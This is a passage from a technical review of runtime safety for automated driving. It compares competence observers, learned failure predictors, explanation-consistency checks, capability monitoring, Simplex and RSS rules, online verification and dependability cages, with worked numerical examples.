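They also calculated the failure rate if the vehicle does not use the planner in the 20 per cent of scenes with the highest predicted risk. Using the definition in the first row, the rate fell from 31.4 per cent to 20.0 per cent with the internal numbers and to 17.1 per cent with the simple predictor. TNO has not published this figure for its score. TNO's correlations correspond to an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60 by the rough conversion above, though for a different planner and dataset.

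Most of the failure definitions compare the planned trajectory with the human driver's, which gives the simple predictor an advantage because it receives the planned trajectory. The last two rows of the table are a fairer test, because neither predictor receives the exact positions that determine the label. The AUROC is lower in those rows, at about 0.7 for passing too close to another road user, so it is harder to predict that a planner will drive dangerously than that it will drive differently from a human.

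A predictor can also score well by learning which manoeuvres produce more errors. The navigation command alone predicted errors in direction with an AUROC of 0.795, since VAD makes more of these errors when turning. Among sharply curved paths, no predictor did much better than chance. A vehicle that relied on such a predictor might treat every turn as dangerous, whether or not it was.

A predictor given only the vehicle's state and the command, without the trajectory or any other information about the scene, reached 0.753 for the first definition in the table. TNO's score would also have to beat this simple predictor.

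Learned predictors need recorded failures to train on, and they can only be expected to recognise similar ones. A predictor trained on failed turns may not notice when a planner misjudges a tram. The predictors' output is also hard to explain, since an engineer cannot tell from a risk of 0.8 which part of the scene is the problem. The experiments on VAD used recorded driving, so they do not show whether a warning would come early enough to prevent an accident.

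The written explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 are a more readable signal. Yu and colleagues checked whether each trajectory carried out the manoeuvre in its explanation. A rule-based check did poorly, so they gave language models the explanation, the trajectory and its position relative to the lane. The best model flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. Even a check that always judged consistency correctly would have raised 19 false alarms, because many trajectories that differ from their explanations are harmless.

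The test also used human screening that a vehicle would not have. The researchers started with 150 plans and removed 50 whose explanations people had judged unreliable, for example because they mentioned a vehicle ahead that was actually in another lane. The removed plans included eight more unsafe ones. A consistency check also cannot detect a plan that faithfully carries out a bad intention, as two of the nine unsafe plans and five of the 15 plans from hazardous scenes did.

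### Monitoring the vehicle's capabilities

Capability monitoring starts with the condition of the vehicle's sensors, motors and software. It builds on the Braunschweig skill graphs, which divide driving into abilities that depend on one another. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) turns such a graph into a working monitor for a research vehicle with four electric motors.

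The monitor is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probable state of each item depends on the states of the items that feed into it. The bottom level contains parts that the vehicle can measure, such as the motors and the position filter. The levels above contain functions such as the powertrain, then capabilities such as accelerating, decelerating and estimating the vehicle's own motion. The top level is the ability to control the vehicle's speed during a particular manoeuvre.

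Each item has four possible states, which are good, probably good, probably bad and bad. Experts write rules for how the states combine. One of them makes speed control bad if motion estimation is good, deceleration is probably good and acceleration is bad. The software turns the rules into probabilities, then summarises the result for each item in one number:

b = 0.5 + (B₁ + wB₂ − wB₃ − B₄) / 2

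B₁ to B₄ are the probabilities of the four states, ordered from good to bad, and Schubert and colleagues set w to 0.33. An item gets a value of 1 if it is certainly good, 0.665 if it is "probably good", 0.335 if it is "probably bad" and 0 if it is certainly bad.

The monitor was tested on data recorded from the real vehicle, with faults inserted. The vehicle drives along a straight road at 50 km/h and can maintain its speed or stop. After two seconds, one motor fails, and the value for acceleration falls from 90 to about 63 per cent. If two motors fail, it falls to about 37 per cent. The value for deceleration stays at 90 per cent or above because the vehicle still has its hydraulic brakes. Later, the position estimate becomes less accurate, as it might where buildings block satellite signals, and the value for motion estimation drops to about 37 per cent.

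After one motor fails and the position estimate worsens, the value for maintaining speed falls as low as 34 per cent. With two failed motors, the minimum is about 27 per cent. The value for stopping remains much higher. Schubert and colleagues suggest ruling out any manoeuvre with a value below 50 per cent, so the vehicle should stop in both cases. Separate values are more useful than a single warning for the whole vehicle because they identify a manoeuvre it can still perform.

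The monitor would not react in the same way to an unfamiliar junction. If the vehicle arrives at its first roundabout with its motors, brakes and sensors working properly, every input to the Bayesian network is good, so the vehicle's capability values stay high. None of the inputs describes the road layout or the planner's training. Surroundings can affect the result only through the equipment, as when tall buildings disturb the satellite signal. TNO's observer would give the roundabout a low score but would not react to a failed motor on a familiar road.

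Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor lacks situational awareness and that its rules apply only to the scenario they tested. Extending the rules by hand would be a lot of work, since an item that depends on four motors, each with four possible states, needs 256 rules to cover every combination. The values also come from expert judgement, so a value of 63 per cent for acceleration does not mean that the vehicle will accelerate successfully 63 times out of 100. A combined system could add a planner's competence score to the Bayesian network as an input, but experts would still have to decide how much it should affect each manoeuvre.

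### A planner that uses the estimate

Pohland and Tomlin let the planner itself use a competence estimate to choose a route. The planner is conventional, and the estimate concerns an image classifier that identifies types of terrain as the vehicle drives across a simulated lunar landscape. The classifier's training images contained no astronauts or human-made structures, but the vehicle meets both during the test.

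They define competence as the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. This probability is at least as high as the product of two others:

competence ≥ P(correct | familiar image) × P(familiar image)

The first probability is the classifier's own confidence. The second comes from an autoencoder and is based on how well it can rebuild the image. If the classifier is 95 per cent confident but the image has only a 10 per cent chance of being familiar, the product is 0.095, so an unfamiliar image gets a low score even when the classifier is confident.

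The software also maps competence within the image. It divides the image into regions, hides one at a time and uses a network to fill in the missing part. The network can easily fill in familiar ground but not an astronaut. The scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. The novelty scores for VAD performed much worse, but the tasks were very different. An astronaut in an otherwise empty landscape is probably a much clearer novelty than anything in the VAD test, and detecting a strange object is easier than predicting a planner's errors.

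Pohland and Tomlin compared five planners that used the competence estimate in different ways with one that didn't use it. Some of the five backed up and turned when competence was low. Others calculated many possible paths, removed those that crossed regions of low competence and chose the best of the rest. Each planner drove 50 trials.

| Estimate used | Response to low competence | Reached the goal in time | Collided at least once |
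|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% |

A vehicle could collide and still reach its goal, so the first row adds up to more than 100 per cent. Using some estimate has a large benefit, but the differences between the last four planners are small. For example, collision rates of 2 and 4 per cent mean collisions in one and two trials.

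The planner that used only the score for the whole image avoided most collisions but ran out of time in 90 per cent of its trials. The score did not show where the problem was, so the planner kept backing up and turning. TNO's observer also produces one number for the whole scene. Trajectory supervision can use that number to detect that something is unfamiliar, but not to determine which path would be better.

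Building the estimate into the planner solves this problem when the unfamiliar thing is in one place that the vehicle can drive around. It is less useful when the whole situation is unfamiliar. For example, a planner that has never learned to use a roundabout cannot avoid the difficulty by choosing another path through it. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge that their method assumes unfamiliar objects in the image cause the low competence. They also report that the vehicle still hit obstacles outside its camera's view because it did not remember what it had seen earlier.

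When a separate observer gives the planner a low score, another module can overrule the planner. In the lunar system, an error in the estimate directly affects the planned path, and the published design has no other module to catch it. Engineers could combine the two arrangements, using a regional map to choose paths and a separate score to decide whether to rely on the planner.

### Comparison of the methods

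The table includes TNO's later score, which combines coverage and complexity. "Access" means what engineers need from the network they are judging, or from the vehicle, to build the estimator.

| Method | Inputs | Access needed | Can people read the result? | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and complexity score | Road situation and counts of training scenes | Training data, but not the planner | Yes, as named situations | Anything without a pattern; vehicle faults; bad trajectories |
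| TNO's 2021 hybrid | Measurements of road users, lanes and visibility | Training data and the network's predictions | Yes, as importance and doubt | Unusual combinations of measurements; one doubt among many familiar vehicles |
| Dropout or ensembles | Several answers to the same input | The network's design and training | Partly; the spread is clear but its cause is not | Errors that all versions share |
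| Out-of-distribution detection | Camera image or internal features | Training data, sometimes the network's internals | Rarely | Failures in familiar-looking scenes |
| Learned failure predictor | Internal features, or vehicle state and trajectory | Recorded successes and failures | Rarely | Failures unlike the recorded ones |
| Explanation check | Written explanation, trajectory and lane map | A driving model that outputs explanations | Yes | Unreliable explanations; bad intentions carried out faithfully |
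| Capability monitoring | Error signals and measurements of equipment quality | Vehicle diagnostics and expert rules | Yes, through the graph | Unfamiliar situations with healthy equipment |
| Competency-aware navigation | Camera image and classifier confidence | The classifier's training images and outputs | Yes, as a map of the image | Obstacles outside the camera's view; unfamiliarity without a location |

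## How competence observation differs from runtime safety monitors

A runtime safety monitor checks whether a vehicle's state or planned trajectory meets stated safety conditions. If a learned planner outputs a path through a parked van, the monitor compares the path with the van's position and rejects it. TNO's competence observer estimates how much the vehicle should rely on the planner in such scenes, without receiving the path.

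The two modules also depend on different information. A safety monitor needs rules, physical limits and the positions of other road users. It needs no training data, so engineers can use it with any planner, including a hand-written one. The observer needs the training data but no definition of good driving. A monitor therefore fails when a rule is missing, while the observer misjudges the planner when the number of past examples is a poor guide to skill.

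### The Simplex pattern

Many runtime safety monitors follow the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify its safety, though it may perform worse in other respects. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state and switches between the two controllers.

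One example is a vehicle that has to stop at a given place on the shoulder lane. The baseline controller can do this as long as the remaining distance is at least v² / 2b, where v is the speed and b is the comfortable braking rate. The decision module switches to the baseline controller before the vehicle reaches this limit. It calculates where the vehicle would be if the advanced controller accelerated as hard as possible for two more control cycles, and switches immediately if the baseline controller could no longer stop in time from there.

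Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s and each cycle lasts one second. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s², so it needs 16.7 metres to stop. Two seconds of full acceleration would take it 24 metres and raise its speed to 14 m/s, from which it would need another 32.7 metres to stop. The decision module therefore switches when the stopping place is less than 56.7 metres away. Because this margin allows for the worst the advanced controller could do, the decision module needs no information about how well engineers trained that controller.

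*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a variation called Certified Control. The main controller must give the monitor a certificate with evidence that its action is safe. The monitor forwards the action only if it approves the certificate, and otherwise blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

### A distance rule with numbers

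A decision module needs a precise condition for switching. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, provides such conditions for common traffic scenarios. As Kobayashi and colleagues explain, each RSS rule consists of a condition and a proper response. For a vehicle following another, the condition is a minimum distance, and the proper response is to brake when the vehicle is about to violate that distance.

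Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the distance condition in a form that includes the reaction time. Rearranged, the gap must be larger than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the speed of the following vehicle and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The rule assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at the rate c until it stops. The follower accelerates at the rate a throughout the reaction time ρ, then brakes at the rate b.

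Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The follower takes one second to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 16 metres while reacting and 36.1 metres while braking. The vehicle ahead needs 14.1 metres to stop. The required gap is 16 + 36.1 − 14.1, or about 38 metres. If engineers assume that the follower also brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap falls to 20 metres. A trajectory that keeps a 30-metre gap is therefore safe only under the second assumption.

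RSS aims to keep the automated vehicle from causing accidents, not to prevent every accident. If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the gap is immediately too small, but that driver has broken an RSS principle that applies to all road users. The rule also ignores the planner's training, so it requires the same 38-metre gap on a street that makes up half the training data and on one that is absent from it.

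### Checking each trajectory against possible movements

The distance rule covers one pair of vehicles in one kind of traffic. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) describes a more general method, called online verification because it runs while the vehicle drives. The method accounts for every movement that other road users could make within set limits.

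In each planning cycle, the software first calculates the area that every detected road user could occupy over the next few seconds. It then takes the beginning of the planner's trajectory and adds a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from it and brings the vehicle to a safe state. In their motorway example, the fail-safe trajectory swerves onto the shoulder. Next, the software calculates the area that the automated vehicle itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imprecise steering. The path is safe if the two areas never overlap:

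E(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every time t up to the end of the path

E(t) is the area the automated vehicle could occupy at time t, and O(t) is the area other road users could occupy. If the path passes, the vehicle starts following it and stores the fail-safe part. If no path passes in the next cycle, the vehicle follows the stored fail-safe trajectory, which remains safe because the earlier calculation covered everything the other road users could do.

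The verification depends heavily on the limits assumed for other road users' motion. Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s². A car that brakes this hard from 30 m/s is 16 metres behind its constant-speed position after two seconds and about 64 metres behind it after four. The area that other vehicles could occupy grows so quickly that it would soon block the whole road, so the software verifies only a short path. It also assumes at first that others obey certain traffic rules, such as not entering a lane for oncoming traffic, and drops an assumption for any road user who breaks it. For pedestrians, the limit in the experiments is 0.6 m/s². At that limit, a standing pedestrian could move only 1.2 metres in two seconds, less than a child running into the road would cover.

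A fail-safe trajectory also has to be short. Braking to a stop from 15 m/s takes five seconds at a comfortable 3 m/s², but less than two at 8 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that comfortable emergency manoeuvres require longer predictions, which enlarges the predicted occupied areas and makes the vehicle more likely to drive too cautiously.

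### The Supervisor

A trajectory can avoid every other road user and still be dangerous, for example because it takes a bend too fast. Stahl and colleagues therefore designed a monitor called the Supervisor to check a wider list of conditions. They model the vehicle's surroundings as a set of subsystems, such as the road, other road users and traffic signs, and consider what could go wrong at the vehicle's connection to each.

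Six criteria apply to a planned trajectory. The vehicle must perceive all objects correctly, and the trajectory must match the vehicle's real position. The trajectory must not cause a collision, demand more grip than the tyres have, exceed what the vehicle can do, or break the applicable rules of conduct. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides the check for collisions with moving objects.

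The grip check combines braking and cornering. On a bend with a radius of 25 metres, a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s has a sideways acceleration of 12² / 25, or about 5.8 m/s². If it also brakes at 4 m/s², the combined demand is √(5.8² + 4²), or about 7 m/s². Dry asphalt might allow 8.8 m/s² and wet asphalt 5.9 m/s², so the same trajectory would pass the check in the dry and fail it in the wet, although TNO's observer would give the same score in both cases.

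The Supervisor sits between the planner and the controllers and classifies every trajectory as safe or unsafe. The planner cannot bypass it, and must supply both a driving trajectory and an emergency trajectory that ends at a standstill. If either fails the check, the vehicle follows the last emergency trajectory that passed. Stahl and colleagues demonstrated the concept on an autonomous racing car, in simulated scenarios and on data from a real vehicle.

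They assume that the perception data, including the available grip, are correct, and leave verification to another function. They also state that their method of finding criteria helps engineers build a full list but cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

### Four combinations

A vehicle with both modules can meet any of four combinations. The examples in the table use the 38-metre distance from the RSS calculation.

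| | The trajectory passes the check | The trajectory fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Following a car along a city street at 45 metres | Following the same car at 20 metres |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | Stopping on a roundabout to let another car enter | Driving straight across the central island of a roundabout |

On the city street at 45 metres, neither module gives a reason to intervene. At 20 metres, the monitor's check alone should determine whether to intervene. A high competence score means that errors should be rare on this street, but it does not justify ignoring one that the monitor has already found.

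The path across the roundabout's central island fails any check that includes the edge of the road, so the competence score isn't needed to reject it. The score can still help choose the response. Without it, trajectory supervision might only bend the path around the wrong side of the island, which would pass the road-edge check without making the planner any better at roundabouts. A low score is a reason to replace the trajectory here, whereas on the city street slowing down would probably be enough.

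The stop on the roundabout is the most important case for competence observation. Suppose the planner learned to drive in a European city where traffic from the right has priority at unmarked crossings. Cars also enter roundabouts there from the right, but they usually have to give way to traffic already on the roundabout. The planner applies the crossing rule and stops to let a car in. Nothing is in the vehicle's way, and it brakes gently and stays in its lane. Most monitors treat standing still as a safe state, and RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping enough distance. The trajectory therefore passes every check unless somebody has written a rule about priority on roundabouts.

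TNO's observer has a pattern for driving on a roundabout, so its score would be low there if the training data had few such scenes. Engineers could add roundabout rules to a runtime safety monitor, but they would need a separate rule for each mistake the planner might make, such as signalling wrongly, choosing the wrong lane or missing its exit. The observer's one pattern covers all of these mistakes, because engineers only have to name the situation, not work out what could go wrong in it.

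The pattern also covers correct trajectories. If the vehicle's trajectories through 100 roundabouts all pass the check but the planner misjudges priority in five of them, a low score for roundabouts leads to 100 warnings. Of these, 95 are unnecessary, and the observer cannot tell them from the other five.

Both methods can also miss the same situation. If engineers leave tram stops out of both the rules and the patterns, a vehicle could pass the safety check and receive a high competence score while driving past a tram as its doors open.

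### The simulated left turn

Both methods can miss a failure. In AITHENA's simulated left turn, the vehicle crossed the boundaries of its route, but neither module would intervene because the scene was familiar and the checks passed.

Aranjuelo and colleagues write that trajectory supervision could intercept such errors if it took the route boundaries into account. This is true, but they learned which condition was missing only after they saw the vehicle cross the line. Another part of the AITHENA project proposed a collision check and a check on whether a trajectory comes close to the limit of the tyres' grip. A path across a boundary can pass both checks if it causes no collision and the vehicle can physically drive it.

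The planner copied bad turns from the simulator's driver, and the competence observer would have counted those turns as experience. If the sufficient number of scenes is set at 2,000, a planner trained on 2,000 scenes of badly driven turns gets a coverage of 1, the same as one trained on 2,000 scenes of good turns. If trajectory supervision relied more on the planner when the score was high, the bad examples would make the vehicle less likely to correct a bad turn.

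Engineers could reduce this problem by running the trajectory checks on the training examples and counting only the ones that pass, so that the count measures experience of driving that meets the rules. This would still have failed in the left turn, because the check did not include the boundaries and would have accepted the simulator's driver too.

### The dependability cage

A passed check is less reassuring in a situation that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology developed the dependability cage to address this problem. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes its two parts. The qualitative monitor checks whether the system behaves correctly and safely, on the assumption that the situation conforms to the specification. The quantitative monitor tests that assumption by checking whether training or testing covered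 the situation.

One function in the qualitative monitor calculates which actions would be correct and safe in the present situation, and a second component checks whether the system's action is among them. On a motorway with a car alongside on the left, for example, the safe actions might include staying in the lane and slowing down, but not changing to the left. If the system starts to change lanes, the monitor reports a violation. If the system stays in its lane, it passes the check, but the quantitative monitor may find that nobody has tested such a situation. The vehicle then has a warning that the pass may be weak evidence of safety, which is the warning it needs in the roundabout stop.

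For years, the Clausthal group's vehicle projects used only the checks on behaviour. By 2021, researchers had tried the qualitative monitor on a prototype for motorway driving with data from German roads. The quantitative monitor was still a proposal, which researchers planned in the 2021 paper to build with an autoencoder. Aniculaesei and colleagues then built a cage for VanAssist, a parcel delivery project, without the quantitative monitor. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) reports that the LogiSmile project also omitted this monitor because it was outside the project's focus.

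The VanAssist cage monitors the state of the vehicle instead of its planned trajectory. It uses the current speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around the vehicle, based on the braking path, and checks that zone for obstacles with laser sensors. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image and declares it invalid if it is too blurred. Aniculaesei and colleagues tested this version with a model car in the laboratory and a full-size vehicle on a test track. A roundabout missing from the training data would not have triggered either check.

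The names of the two monitors have since changed. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) calls the quantitative monitor the situation monitor and the qualitative monitor the function monitor. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) implement both and call them the Anomaly Monitor and the Function Monitor.

However, their version judges the vehicle's perception, not its planner. Several different learned models detect objects at the same time. The Function Monitor compares their results, and if one model deviates too far from the others, the vehicle stops using that model's output. The Anomaly Monitor detects objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the vehicle switches from all the learned models to a simple method that groups laser measurements by shape and size, treating rectangles as vehicles and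 cylinders as pedestrians.

The difference between these responses makes sense because the other models can outvote one that makes a mistake in an ordinary scene, but an unfamiliar object may mislead all of them in the same way, in which case voting would not help. Similarly, a vehicle could correct a single bad trajectory in a familiar scene, but on unfamiliar roads it would need a planner that does not depend on the same experience.

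Aslam and colleagues report extensive vehicle tests of both monitors. Good results for the monitors would not show that the vehicle drives more safely after it switches to the simple method, which may itself confuse a narrow tree with a person. The Anomaly Monitor would also be of little use at an unfamiliar roundabout, where every object may be an ordinary car or kerb and only their arrangement is new to the planner.

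A smaller system, SMIRK, combines similar checks for automatic emergency braking. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe one part that detects camera images that differ from the training data and another that applies simple rules, such as requiring a detected pedestrian to be consistent with the laws of physics. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians but does not plan a route through traffic, so it has far fewer situations to cover than a learned planner.

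### Checking whether the journey can still succeed

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Kobayashi and colleagues mention a vehicle that has to reach the shoulder but stays trapped in its original lane because it accounts only for its distance from the car ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor for such errors. Before the vehicle carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if the vehicle will remain safe and can still pass its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach the goal within its remaining budget.

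They tested it in a simple motorway simulator by inserting faulty commands, such as one that skips a checkpoint. Each method completed 108 runs. A fallback here is a cautious manoeuvre that stays in the lane and slows down.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
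| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The safety-only monitors scored zero because the test gave them no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. The comparison in the last two rows is more informative. The monitor that considered only the present state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the vehicle completed no more missions with it than without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened too late. A competence observer has the same problem if its score falls only after the vehicle has entered the roundabout.

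Tsai and Hariri's monitor failed in 30 runs, and the vehicle had started a fallback in all of them. In 24 runs, the failure concerned driving safety, such as a collision. The monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all in nine, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of the failures. At the prediction length that Tsai and Hariri recommend, the monitor also rejected 8 per cent of feasible commands in runs without any faults.

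In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned controller completed 28 per cent of missions alone, 25 per cent with a monitor for driving safety and 75 per cent with the mission monitor. The controller had not learned the mission's rules, so this was partly a test of a planner outside its training. The mission monitor could help without estimating the controller's competence because engineers had written down what a successful mission required.

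### Checking a trajectory against its explanation

The consistency check by Yu and colleagues compares a trajectory with Alpamayo 1.5's written explanation. It does not directly establish whether the trajectory is safe or the scene familiar, but a mismatch can indicate a problem. Of the 100 plans with reliable explanations, 26 had a trajectory that did not match. Human annotators judged 27 per cent of these unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of the plans that matched.

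A curved road can make it hard to check whether a trajectory matches its explanation. In one case, the explanation described a small move to the left, but the trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the vehicle's original direction because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the vehicle had moved from 1 metre on the right to half a metre on the left, as described. Yu and colleagues found that language models detected inconsistencies better when given positions relative to the lane. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of inconsistencies found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the model. A check with fixed rules scored 0.38.

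Yu and colleagues also tested a simple safety monitor on the same plans. It raised an alarm if another road user was inside the area that the vehicle could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones, whereas the best consistency check flagged seven unsafe plans and 18 safe ones. The monitor is very basic, and Yu and colleagues do not present it as representative of good ones. With only nine unsafe plans, a difference of three detections is also weak evidence.

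The explanations were least reliable for demanding manoeuvres, where a second opinion is most useful. Annotators accepted 61 of 75 explanations about keeping to a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about giving way. Most of the unreliable explanations described something the camera images did not support.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the better language models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, took about a tenth of a second but raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe plans. In a separate test with a small model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 per cent but lowered the share of inconsistencies found from 88 to 60 per cent.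 All these tests used stored plans, so no alarm affected the driving.

### Whether trajectory checks make competence estimates unnecessary

A vehicle with good trajectory checks arguably does not need a competence observer. Pek and colleagues write that engineers can change the planner at any time without losing safety, because the safety layer verifies each trajectory before the vehicle follows it. They conclude that the planner needs no certification, even if it uses machine learning. Prototypes of their modules have only a few thousand lines of code, which engineers can examine with formal methods. If the planner produces nonsense, the vehicle follows its stored fail-safe trajectory.

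On this view, poor competence makes the ride slower and less comfortable but not less safe. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to driving decisions made by a large language model. It always keeps a fail-safe option ready, such as switching to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance. A competence score with a correlation of about −0.1 to the planner's errors is of little use compared with a proof about the exact trajectory the vehicle is about to follow.

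For collisions with detected road users, the argument is convincing as long as the method's assumptions hold. But elsewhere, Pek describes existing online verification methods as not yet ready for autonomous vehicles, partly because they were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* also promises only "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident if others follow the traffic rules.

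The main reply is that a proof covers only what engineers have stated in advance. A proof that the vehicle will not collide does not cover the stop on the roundabout, and a check without route boundaries did not prevent the bad left turn. The Supervisor's list is longer but may still have gaps. A competence estimate could give some warning in situations for which nobody has written the right rule. It could also keep the vehicle from repeatedly relying on its fail-safe trajectory. A planner in a situation it cannot handle may have many trajectories rejected, and repeated braking in traffic is also risky.

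This reply supports having some warning about unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't establish that TNO's score provides one. A trajectory check would catch many of a planner's errors anyway, so there is no benefit in an observer predicting those. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 are bad, and the check rejects 80 of the bad ones and none of the good. The observer is useful only if the remaining 20 have lower scores than the 900 good trajectories. TNO's Boston experiment didn't test this, because it had no trajectory check and compared the score with all of Autobot's errors. If engineers have to choose between adding an observer and adding a known missing rule, such as the route boundaries, the rule is the safer choice because they can test directly whether it works.

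## What the vehicle can do when competence is low

A competence score affects a drive only when another module responds to it. In AITHENA's design, that module is trajectory supervision, but the project's reports do not specify most of its response.

### What AITHENA specifies

Arnautovic and colleagues write that the vehicle should account for low competence and that trajectory supervision can derive "suitable actions" from the score. They describe these actions only by example. In the roundabout scenario, the action is an alternative trajectory that takes the vehicle safely around. The plan does not specify the score at which this should start or the module that computes the alternative. The project's perception use case is slightly more specific. If the vehicle cannot resolve contradictory sensor data, it informs the user and activates a safe mode.

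AITHENA's supervision algorithm works on a trajectory that the learned planner has already produced, so it needs another source for an alternative. If it discards the planner's trajectory at a roundabout, another component must supply one, such as a simple planner that follows the lane centrelines on the map.

Aranjuelo and colleagues list three uses for the knowledge graph: estimating competence, assessing the risk of the vehicle's actions given that competence, and explaining both to people. Their report develops only the competence estimate. The risk assessment would have connected a score to an action, since a low score calls for a different response on an empty road at 20 km/h than in dense traffic at 50 km/h. Braat and colleagues write that the planner's output should not be trusted when competence is low, but they set no threshold and propose no action. AIthena's *Final Event-Summary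 Report* mentions "safer strategies" without naming any.

### Five possible responses

The table compares five responses for a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The braking rates are illustrative, and the ten-second handover time comes from the UN rules discussed below.

| Response | Time needed | Distance covered | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 30 km/h, braking at 2 m/s² | 2.8 s | 31 m | The learned planner still chooses the path |
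| Switch to a rule-based planner that is already running | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | The other planner may be no better here |
| Ask a person to take over | 10 s | 139 m | The person may not be ready |
| Stop, braking at 3 m/s² | 4.6 s | 32 m | The vehicle blocks the road or stops in a bad place |
| Take another route | Until the last suitable junction | Varies | The other route may be unfamiliar too |

Slowing down is the mildest response. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. The vehicle can also keep a larger distance from other road users. However, a planner that would drive the wrong way around a roundabout will still do so at 30 km/h.

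Slowing down also raises the competence score under TNO's formula, because the moving-traffic part of complexity is proportional to the vehicle's speed. If traffic adds 0.2 to complexity at 50 km/h, it adds about 0.12 at 30 km/h. With full coverage, the score therefore rises by 0.08, although the planner is no better at the task. A vehicle that sped up whenever its score recovered could alternate between the two speeds.

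Caution also affects other traffic. AIthena simulated automated vehicles with cautious, normal and aggressive driving styles on a road network modelled on the Dutch town of Heemstede. Cautious vehicles caused the longest delays, especially in congestion, and could reduce safety when traffic was light and a broken-down vehicle was on the road. AIthena warns that these results apply only to the simulated conditions. The cautious vehicles also drove that way all the time, whereas a competence observer would make a vehicle cautious only in certain places.

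Stopping ends the planner's task, but a vehicle that has stopped on a roundabout or just past a bend is a hazard. It also needs a way to continue. In another traffic simulation, Aranjuelo and colleagues modelled a broken-down vehicle that blocked a lane for almost ten minutes. Automated vehicles that did not trust messages from traffic management waited behind it for ten seconds, until a backup such as a remote operator steered them past. The total delay increased with the number of these vehicles. The ten-second wait is an assumption, and a remote operator with several vehicles waiting might take much longer.

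Choosing another route avoids any sudden intervention. Arnautovic and colleagues suggest that traffic management could tell vehicles about roadworks, weather or accidents that would take them outside their ODD, so that the vehicles can avoid them. A route planner could treat low competence in the same way, for instance by adding two minutes to the estimated driving time for an unfamiliar roundabout. But if a carmaker collects training data from its own vehicles and they all avoid roundabouts, the next version of the planner will be trained on no more examples of roundabouts than the current one.

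### Switching to another planner

The quickest response is to use another planner, as in the Simplex architecture. The best evidence on combining a rule-based planner with a learned one comes from Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), who tested their system, *Mosaic*, in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. It combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with the learned planner FlowDrive*, which includes some hand-written post-processing.

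Both planners propose a trajectory at every step. A shared verifier predicts where other road users will be if they keep their current velocity, and rejects any proposal that would cause a collision within two seconds. Mosaic then scores the remaining proposals. The score is zero if a trajectory lies entirely off the road or would take the vehicle too far against traffic. Otherwise it depends mainly on the time to a possible collision, progress along the route and comfort. The vehicle follows the proposal with the higher score. If the verifier rejects both, the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

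The test covered 1,118 scenarios, in which the other vehicles reacted to the automated one. As in the new-city benchmark, a serious safety violation reduces a scenario's score to zero.

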